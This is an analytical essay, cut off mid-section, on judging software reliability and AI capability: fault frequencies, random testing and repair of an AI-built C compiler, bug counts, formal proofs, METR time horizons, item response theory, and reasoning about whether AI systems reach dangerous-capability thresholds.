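In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults cause failures. He used design errors that customers had reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). About a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. About 2 per cent of the faults caused most of the failures, according to *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001).

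Customers could run into such rare faults because there were so many of them. If 10,000 machines run a program continuously, a fault that appears on each machine once in 5,000 years will appear somewhere about twice a year. A fault that appears every five years causes as many failures as a thousand of the rare ones. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from removing the few frequent ones, which users find early. Once those were fixed, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install every fix, because fixes can introduce new faults.

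Adams's data are old, and Derek Jones calls the data set "tiny" in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020). But he notes that it is one of the few public data sets that include how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine use.

The pattern occurs because frequent faults tend to show up first, so testers remove them first and the remaining faults are increasingly rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Testing the system for nearly 12 times as long had made it less than four times as reliable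 by this measure.

### What the compiler's author could not fix

Carlini published a list of the compiler's limitations along with its test results. Claude had started on the assembler and linker last, and they were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. Claude also failed to write a usable generator for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on a PC. The generator's output was over 60 KB, which exceeded Linux's 32 KB limit.

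The compiler's output is also slow. Even with all optimisations on, it is less efficient than GCC's output with all optimisations off. A test on harshanu.space used SQLite, a database program, to check correctness and speed. According to a summary of the results, *Source* (2026), CCC compiled SQLite correctly, but the result ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than GCC's version. The main cause was that the code CCC generates keeps moving values between registers and memory. Both versions would pass a test suite that checks only whether the answers are right.

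Carlini had trouble removing these limitations because fixes broke other features. People have this problem too, and Hatton cites a finding that one correction in seven is itself faulty. If each fix has a probability q of adding one new fault, removing a fault and any that follow from it takes an average of 1/(1 − q) fixes. Removing 100 faults therefore takes about 117 fixes if q is one in seven, 200 if it is one in two, and 1,000 if it is nine in ten. Carlini doesn't give a rate for Opus 4.6, but a high one would explain why the project stalled close to the end.

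### Random testing of the compiler

In March 2026, Regehr (2026) tested CCC with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his own research group. Both generate random C programs to catch miscompilations, where a compiler silently produces code that does the wrong thing.

Csmith builds a program piece by piece from a grammar of C and checks each piece so that the program has only one correct result. The program prints a checksum of its variables. A tester compiles it with several compilers and compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. *Random Testing with YARPGen* (2020) reports that independent compilers very rarely share a bug that gives the same wrong answer. YARPGen can also work out in advance what its programs should print.

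An earlier tester reported that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These results are compatible with a 99 per cent pass rate elsewhere, partly because a long random program gives a compiler many chances to go wrong. If a program has 1,000 operations and the compiler has a 0.015 per cent chance of mishandling each one, it will miscompile about 14 per cent of such programs.

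Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a miscompilation, used another tool to cut the program down to a few lines, and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug and add a test for it. One shortened program does little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the result. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more miscompilations. A run of about 200,000 programs from Csmith, which hadn't been used to choose which bugs to fix, also found none.

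So 11 faults, or fewer, had caused nearly all of the failures that Csmith could trigger, much as Adams's study would suggest. According to Codex's summaries, all but one of the 11 involved the size or sign of integers. Regehr thinks a programmer who hadn't read the C standard carefully might make such mistakes. But he also points out that the agents might have done much worse, by building a compiler so specialised for its original tests that nobody could extend it to C in general. Codex needed only the shortened programs and two good compilers for comparison to remove the remaining miscompilations. This was far easier than Carlini's experience with the last features suggests, although Carlini used a different model.

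People also find the last part of such a project difficult. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to write CIL, a tool that reads and analyses C programs, in two weeks but was still fixing bugs in it a year later.

### How mature compilers did

Judging CCC fairly requires the same kind of test on compilers that people have used for years. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs after three years of testing with Csmith, 79 of them in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested, including commercial compilers for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others.

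They also ran a million random programs through a series of GCC and LLVM versions:

| Compiler | Share of Csmith programs miscompiled |
|---|---|
| CCC before Regehr's fixes | 14% (14 of 101) |
| LLVM 2.4 | 7.5% |
| LLVM 2.5 | 0.18% |
| GCC 3.0.0 | 0.042% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 0.0054% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 0.0002% |
| CCC after 11 fixes | None in about 200,000 |

CCC's original failure rate was about 2,600 times that of GCC 4.5.0 but only about twice that of LLVM 2.4. With a sample of only 101 programs, CCC's true rate could easily have been anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. LLVM's rate fell by a factor of 40 in a single version, which suggests that one or two common faults had caused most of its failures too.

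After the fixes, CCC did better than GCC 4.5.0, which would have miscompiled about 11 programs in 200,000, but this doesn't make CCC a better compiler. Yang and colleagues tested GCC at five optimisation settings, and most of the bugs random testing finds in mature compilers are in their optimisers. According to Regehr, CCC doesn't really optimise, so it avoids much of the work in which GCC makes mistakes. Csmith has also changed since 2011, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

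Regehr doesn't think his group ever found bugs in GCC as basic as CCC's. Yang and colleagues do give one example, in which a compiled comparison treated 1 as larger than 255, but the bug was in a version of GCC that Ubuntu had heavily modified, not in GCC itself. Basic mistakes with integer types can therefore reach users of a respected compiler, but 11 of them at once would be very unusual.

### What a run without failures can establish

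Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with no failures, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After Regehr's clean run of 200,000 Csmith programs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the repaired compiler's failure rate is 3/200,000, or 0.0015 per cent. The compiler could still miscompile one such program in 67,000. To get the bound down to LLVM 2.8's rate of 0.0002 per cent, Regehr would have needed about 1.5 million programs without a failure.

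Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and a tester had no prior opinion about its reliability, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. Aircraft makers have to show that some systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take more than 100,000 years, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a very simple design.

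The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter, each result is independent of the others, the tester notices every failure, and the program being tested stays the same throughout. Regehr's run met most of these conditions, but only for the kind of program that Csmith writes. In 2011 Csmith couldn't generate strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions, and Regehr is sure that CCC has more bugs in areas that his tools don't cover.

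A fixed test suite breaks the conditions more seriously. People choose its tests to cover features or past bugs, so they aren't a random sample of what users do. Many tests also check nearly the same thing. Above all, developers see the failures and change the program until they disappear. The Rust version of Bun passed 1.4 million checks on Linux. Putting that number into the formula gives a failure rate below about two in a million, but the figure is meaningless because Claude kept working until the checks passed. The same checks would be much better evidence if Claude had never seen the results.

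Fixed test suites have the same weakness for human-built compilers. Yang and colleagues concluded that these suites are inadequate for quality control because they leave out unusual combinations of features. RISE, a project to improve software for RISC-V processors, runs Csmith and YARPGen continuously on GCC and still finds bugs that GCC's own test suite misses.

### Estimating the bugs nobody has found

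Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. If half of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. Testers can use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many bugs they have missed.

Suppose one tester finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 bugs are on both lists. The first tester found two thirds of the second tester's bugs, so the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. In a related method, which a National Academies Press publication describes as equivalent to capture–recapture, someone plants known faults in the program. If testing finds 40 of 50 planted faults and 60 real ones, the program probably had about 75 real faults.

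Capture–recapture requires the testers to work independently on the same version, and to recognise when two failures come from the same bug. It also assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, and Adams's study is strong evidence against that. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs, which each tester has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each tester has a 5 per cent chance of finding. On average, each of two testers finds 23 bugs, about 16 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 32, which implies that the testers have missed about three bugs. Since the real total is 120, they have actually missed about 90.

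The same thing happens if we treat YARPGen and Csmith as two testers of CCC. After Codex fixed the 11 bugs YARPGen found, Csmith found no others, so the 11 apparently included every bug Csmith could have found. The formula would put CCC's total at 11, with none left, but the two tools came from the same research group and test similar parts of C. An evaluator would learn more from two methods that differ as much as possible, such as random testing and a careful reading of the code.

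### Bug counts as a measure of two feats

Comparing two programs by their known bugs per line of code can be misleading. CCC's 11 miscompilations in about 100,000 lines come to 0.11 per thousand lines. Ladkin considers fewer than one defect per thousand lines to be good practice. He gives a figure of 0.22 for a system that advises on helicopter landings on ships, which a company known for unusually careful work built in 1997. By this measure, CCC would be twice as good as the landing system, even though it originally miscompiled one in seven Csmith programs.

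The number of bugs reported in a program depends on how much it is used. Shape of Code's *Programming using genetic algorithms* makes this point about climate models that had fewer reported defects than the Apache web server. Apache had millions of users, while each climate model tended to run at a single site. The blog argues that a project can get a low defect count by not looking very hard for defects.

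Bug counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all of the faults found in testing before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in use. Testers had probably examined those modules thoroughly and fixed them, although Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort to confirm this. They don't claim that every system follows the same pattern, but the finding is a good reason not to take a long list of fixed bugs as a sign of poor work.

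People also disagree about what to count. CCC's slow output is arguably a bigger problem for SQLite's users than a rare wrong answer, but a list of miscompilations leaves it out. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes researchers who say that talks on random compiler testing often prompt people to ask whether the bugs matter. Some clearly do, since GCC's developers gave their highest priority rating, which can block a release, to 25 of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported.

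AI now makes it easier to search for bugs. *GapForge* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model writes test programs for parts of a compiler that existing tests don't reach. The tool found five failures in GCC and seven in LLVM, including four miscompilations. One GCC crash came from a declaration that combined three mutually exclusive keywords, which few programmers would write. Finding these bugs raised GCC's known bug count but didn't make GCC any worse. AI can also bring a bug count down quickly, as Codex did with CCC.

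A bug count from 2011 therefore isn't comparable with one from 2026, and a program that AI tools have searched for a week will look worse than one that nobody has searched. A better comparison uses failure rates on the same random tests, with the same time limit and the same definition of failure. Even then, testers can make the rate as high as they like by generating more programs that trigger a known bug, as Yang and colleagues warn about crash rates.

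### How proof removes a class of bugs

A mathematical proof about a program applies to every input within the proof's scope, including one that would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved large parts of it correct, is a good test of how much this helps. Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith for about six CPU-years. They found six miscompilations caused by the unproved part that reads C code, and other problems caused by a gap in the formal description of the processor. But they found no optimiser bugs, which they had found in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the faulty areas, and by early 2011 Csmith could find no more miscompilations in the version under development.

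In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a program, which may not match the real world. They also thought no practical problem was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give near-complete assurance. CompCert's processor bug fits the first concern, but its optimiser is good evidence that the second no longer held by 2011, at least for parts of a compiler.

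Proofs of this kind used to take years of expert work. The seL4 proof, for example, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs rule out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for any input up to a set size.

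That is a much narrower result than seL4's, which covers everything its specification requires the kernel to do. A library can be free of memory errors and still give wrong answers. An evaluator comparing the two feats should therefore compare the statements that were proved, not only the number of programs or the length of the proofs. AI agents have also begun to write verified compilers. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) is about testing and repairing these compilers, since their unproved parts can still contain bugs.

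### When rare failures matter to a threshold

A high failure rate is little protection against a dangerous ability if one success is enough. If an AI system can break into a certain kind of computer in 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 150 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The figure of 150 comes from reversing the 3/n formula (3/0.02 = 150). To show that the success rate is below one in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 representative attempts without a success, and most evaluations of long tasks are far smaller.

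One success matters less if each attempt is expensive or the attacker can't recognise success. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone who makes a biological weapon may not, and may be able to afford only a few attempts.

Replacing a research team is different because the work goes on for years and each result depends on earlier ones. Failures that people or tests notice at once mostly cost money. Suppose each attempt by an AI system costs as much as a person's work, and one attempt in five succeeds. If every failure is obvious, a finished task costs five times as much as it would from a person, which is at the limit of Anthropic's factor of 5. Silent errors are more serious, just as a miscompilation is usually worse than a crash. They can undermine every experiment that builds on the wrong result, and searching for them may take more time than the AI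 system saves.

Human researchers make silent errors too, so a threshold for replacing them shouldn't require perfection. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce overall risk, because surgeons also make mistakes. To judge whether an AI system can replace a team, an evaluator would need to know how often each makes errors that get past review. A 99 per cent pass rate on a test suite doesn't measure this for either of them.

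## Human working time and difficulty for an AI system

METR's time horizon relates the time people need for a task to an AI system's chance of completing it. It therefore comes closer to measuring difficulty as a probability of success than lines of code, function points, person-years or bug counts, which describe a program or the labour behind it and don't include how often AI systems succeed. But evaluators can use the time horizon to compare two feats only if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for AI.

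### Timing people

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to attempt tasks from their own fields and times them. These specialists have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A program scores most of the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts per task at about four.

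The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, it is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average is higher, at 3.7 hours, because the slowest person has more influence on it.

Failed attempts don't count towards a task's recorded human time. In METR's original study, people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Suppose two people finish in 3 and 5 hours, while two others run out of time but would have needed 12 and 20. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the two successful attempts, 3.9 hours. With all four included, it would be 7.7 hours.

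The people METR times also start without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take. But Sumner's estimate for porting Bun by hand was for engineers who already knew the code. Two very different human times can therefore both be correct for the same work, depending on whether the people doing it already know the project.

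### From human time to a time horizon

METR runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds and t is the task's human time in minutes. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and the logarithm on the left is natural. A more capable system has a higher α. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of t subtracts β from the left-hand side. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

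Suppose an AI system has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. Then α/β is 7, and its time horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same curve gives its chances on other tasks:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

A horizon of about two hours refers to how long the tasks take people. METR ignores the AI system's own working time, which is typically several times shorter on tasks the system completes. The horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability, and this system's horizon at 80 per cent is a fifth as long as at 50 per cent.

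METR chose the logistic curve because it fits the data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it with an exponential curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The exponential curve assumes the same risk of failure in every hour of work, so a system with a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task has a 25% chance on a four-hour one. Both curves ranked the AI models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. Neither curve explains why systems fail on long tasks, which may have harder steps as well as more of them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that it is an open empirical question whether long and short tasks begin in comparable ways.

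### The November 2026 results

In METR's original study, time horizons doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. A year later, the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

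On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original rate.

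The human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. In the earlier set, METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, sometimes because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, says guesses were more common among the long tasks.

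Timing four human attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of work, and doing the same for 50 such tasks would take 8,000 hours, or more than four person-years. So METR has good reason to use estimates, but the finding that AI systems can do a week of human work depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### Tasks that take people equally long

GPT-5's results suggest that the time people need is a poor guide to whether two particular tasks are equally hard for an AI system. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

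If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of these tasks, six independent attempts would give six successes or six failures on only about 3 per cent of them (2 × 0.5⁶). The actual share was about two thirds. The even chance is therefore an average over the set, and few individual tasks are close to it. If two of the tasks are picked at random, there is about a 22 per cent chance that GPT-5 solved one on every attempt and the other on none. Two such tasks differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5, although people take about as long over both.

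Other AI systems show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and calculated that, if human time alone determined the chance of success, repeated runs of one system on one task would all end the same way about 60 per cent of the time. The runs actually did so 83 per cent of the time. Repeating a task with the same system therefore adds less information than giving the system another task.

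Tasks that take humans different amounts of time can also be about equally hard for AI. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve that never falls, and used the same curve for all 26 systems. In their fit, difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily below and above that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

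When fitted to part of the data and used to predict the rest, the curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

The flat stretch matters little for systems that can do tasks that take a human a week, but there may be another among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the difficulty curve could be unusually flat or steep beyond the range of the old tasks, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it. Until METR or someone else checks, nobody can be sure that an 80-hour task is any harder for an AI system than a 40-hour one.

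### Item response theory and BRIDGE

Evaluators can also infer a task's difficulty from which AI systems succeed at it, without using human time. They can do this with item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. In an exam, a question is hard if only strong candidates answer it correctly, and a candidate is strong if they answer hard questions correctly. A statistician knows neither the difficulties nor the abilities in advance, so they estimate both together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable.

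Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply a version of the theory to AI systems:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The AI system has an ability θ, and the task has a difficulty b on the same scale. If the two are equal, the system succeeds half the time. The number a is the task's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. For a system with an ability of 1, the formula gives these chances:

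| Task difficulty b | Chance if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% |

Two tasks with the same b can therefore differ in difficulty for a given system. If their discriminations differ, a system is equally likely to succeed at both only if its ability equals b. Nguyen and Fithian's version avoids this by giving every task the same discrimination, but its fit is less flexible.

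The difficulty scale, b, has no natural unit. Liu and colleagues gave it one by comparing the difficulties of 170 METR tasks with their human times. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra point of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so if tasks of difficulty 1 take people an hour, tasks of difficulty 3 should take about five. This conversion lets them use AI results alone to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed, including machine-learning competitions and hacking contests. They also estimated that horizons were doubling about every six months, close to METR's original figure.

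An R² of 0.81 is high, but the tasks range from about a second to 16 hours of human work. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, human times would typically differ from the line's prediction by a factor of about 4. The line makes it easy to distinguish a one-minute task from a ten-hour one, but is much less useful for comparing two tasks that would each take a few hours.

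Item response theory also needs many AI systems to attempt each task, and some of them must succeed. Liu and colleagues left out hacking challenges that no system solved because the difficulty estimates for them would have been unreliable. Most large feats have been attempted by only one system, although Carlini gave his compiler project to several Claude models. Running it on a dozen systems would cost up to $240,000 at $20,000 an attempt. The results would place the compiler on a scale of difficulty for AI without anyone having to guess how many person-years it would take people to write.

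### How wrong the human times could be

METR's analysis treats each human time as if it were exact. In a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
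| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 up or down |

The factor of 2.3 is hypothetical rather than measured. It assumes that METR's human times were all too high, or all too low, by about as much as one person's time differs from another's. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then correspond to anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This is expected, because an error that affects all human times equally moves every horizon by the same factor and leaves their growth unchanged. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and AI progress would look slower than it is.

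Estimates for single large projects can be even less certain. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree ranges from 2 to 17 weeks, even though gotree is a finished program whose behaviour anyone can examine.

A study of OpenAI's Codex project suggests that estimators can agree on which of two jobs is longer without agreeing on how long each takes. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to the code. It cautioned the models that line counts are a weak signal.

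The models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. But on the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The ratio between two estimates can be right even when both are far too high, as with the formulas Kemerer tested. An evaluator comparing two feats should therefore use the same estimators for both.

The models could also agree and all be wrong. METR found that AI estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of human ones, but its AI judges had full records of the work, whereas Epoch AI's judges saw only the finished changes. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to estimate how long 500 software fixes would take a human. People had already sorted the fixes into broad time categories, and the model overestimated all 194 fixes in the shortest category (under 15 minutes).

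Epoch AI used the estimates to study how much engineers produce with AI. On 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The same caution applies to the human time for any feat that nobody would have attempted without AI.

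### Why some long tasks are easy for AI

Human time includes everything that slows people down, such as typing, reading manuals and learning how similar programs work. Much of this takes an AI system very little effort. METR notes that AI agents take fewer actions than people, often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. A task that takes people a long time mainly for these reasons may be easy for an AI system.

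Test oracles help AI systems with one of their main weaknesses on long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents often seemed to struggle more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with single steps. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If a test oracle catches nine in ten of its mistakes, and the agent fixes all of those, the figure rises to 90 per cent. The oracle makes the task far easier for AI, though it may hardly change the time a human needs.

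The time each test takes also matters. In two weeks, an agent can run a one-minute test about 20,000 times, but it can complete a two-day experiment only seven times unless it has enough computing power to run several at once. People benefit from fast tests too, but they get tired and rarely want to try thousands of small variations.

Human working time on a familiar design may include time spent learning things an AI system already knows. An engineer who has never written a compiler may spend weeks learning how compilers assign variables to registers. The models that wrote Claude's C compiler had probably learned this from open-source compilers in their training data, as Lattner argues. Most of this difference disappears if the human time comes from a compiler specialist, so an evaluator needs to know whose time it was.

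Work that splits into independent parts also complicates the comparison. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Many people, or many copies of an AI system, could work on the problems in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

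The gotree toolkit is in between. If each of its 40 commands took an engineer a day, the whole job would take eight working weeks, which is within Epoch AI's range. But much of the work would be one-day tasks, and an AI system with a horizon of a few days might manage each of them. It would still have to get all 40 commands right, which is hard without a way to find mistakes, as with the 400 data-entry forms. Splitting a task therefore helps most when a test oracle can check each part.

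The port of Bun had all these advantages, and its human time would have been a very bad predictor of success. Sumner estimated that the port would take three engineers a year, which is about 5,500 hours, or 137 working weeks. An AI system with a horizon of one working week and a success curve as steep as in the earlier example would have about a 1 per cent chance of completing a task that long, yet Claude completed the port in 11 days. Sumner supervised it closely, and METR would hardly treat a translation of 1,448 files as a single indivisible task, but the figure in hours doesn't reflect those conditions either.

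### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would be easier to interpret with a comparison to human proposals, since professional evaluators may reject most of those too.

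METR had also found earlier that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good results. Automatic checks can therefore make a task easier both by giving the model feedback while it works and by making it practical to train the model on similar tasks.

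Building a program to pass a test suite and choosing a research direction might each take a person a week, but they probably differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that supports this outside software too. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

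Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do in real work. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He estimates that the best system at the start of September should have had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, whereas the companies' data imply about 12 and 9 minutes.

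Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam himself lists. If 15 per cent of real requests are impossible, for example because essential information is missing, an AI system has to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. The 80 per cent horizon of the system in the earlier example would then fall from 26 minutes to 5, with no change in the system's ability. This fivefold drop is still well short of a 33-fold one. If more than 20 per cent of requests were impossible, no system could have an 80 per cent horizon.

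### Lewis's objection and the case for time horizons

A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. He argues that people need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Benchmark scores, time horizons and other measures capture something related to capability, but equal steps on them may correspond to very unequal steps in capability.

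Suppose three models have time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The second improvement is twice as large as the first when measured in hours, but the same size when measured in doublings. If a two-hour task is barely harder for AI than a one-hour task, the first improvement was trivial. The models rank in the same order under all three descriptions, and the horizons alone aren't enough to determine which description is right.

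The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a concrete example of Lewis's problem, and item response theory solves only part of it. In their version of the theory, each extra point of ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount, so the scale has equal intervals for success on METR's tasks. But Lewis could reply that success on METR's tasks isn't the same as capability.

His argument weakens a comparison of two feats less than it weakens a claim about the pace of progress. An evaluator can find that two feats are equally hard for a given AI system by comparing its success rates on them, which does not require a scale of general capability.

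There is still a good case for using time horizons, because human time predicts AI success well over a wide range of software tasks and is easy to understand. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, after rescaling, their direct estimates of each system's ability matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart orders and spaces AI systems much as a more flexible method does, even if its figures aren't always accurate as times. Nguyen and Fithian recommend keeping time horizons but publishing them with plots of how human time relates to difficulty for AI.

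Rapid progress also makes some errors less important. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 2.3-fold in a little over four months. A 2.3-fold error in all of METR's human times would therefore shift the estimated date when AI systems reached a given horizon by only about four months.

Human working time is less reliable for comparing two particular feats, because errors can't average out as they can over hundreds of tasks. It can still rule out obvious mismatches, such as an hour's work against a month's. For feats of similar length, an evaluator would learn more by giving both to the same few AI systems, with equally good tests, and counting how often each system succeeds.

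## Whether a threshold can rest on an equivalence claim

An evaluator can't give an AI system the jobs of Anthropic's whole research staff and see what happens. Someone applying such a threshold has to reason from a feat the system has already achieved, usually in this form:

1. The AI system achieved feat A.
2. A is at least as hard as reference feat B in the relevant respects.
3. An AI system that can achieve B has the dangerous ability.
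4. Therefore, the AI system has reached the threshold.

Suppose A is Claude's port of Bun, and B is writing an AI company's model-training software from scratch. The dangerous ability is doing the work of the company's research staff. An evaluator might be 90 per cent sure that Claude achieved the port. Given that, they might be 70 per cent sure that the port was at least as hard as writing the training software. Given both, they might be 60 per cent sure that a system able to write the training software could replace the staff. The probability that all three premises hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent. The probability that Claude has reached the threshold is at least that high, since it might be able to replace the staff even if one of the premises is false.

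### Whether the system achieved the feat

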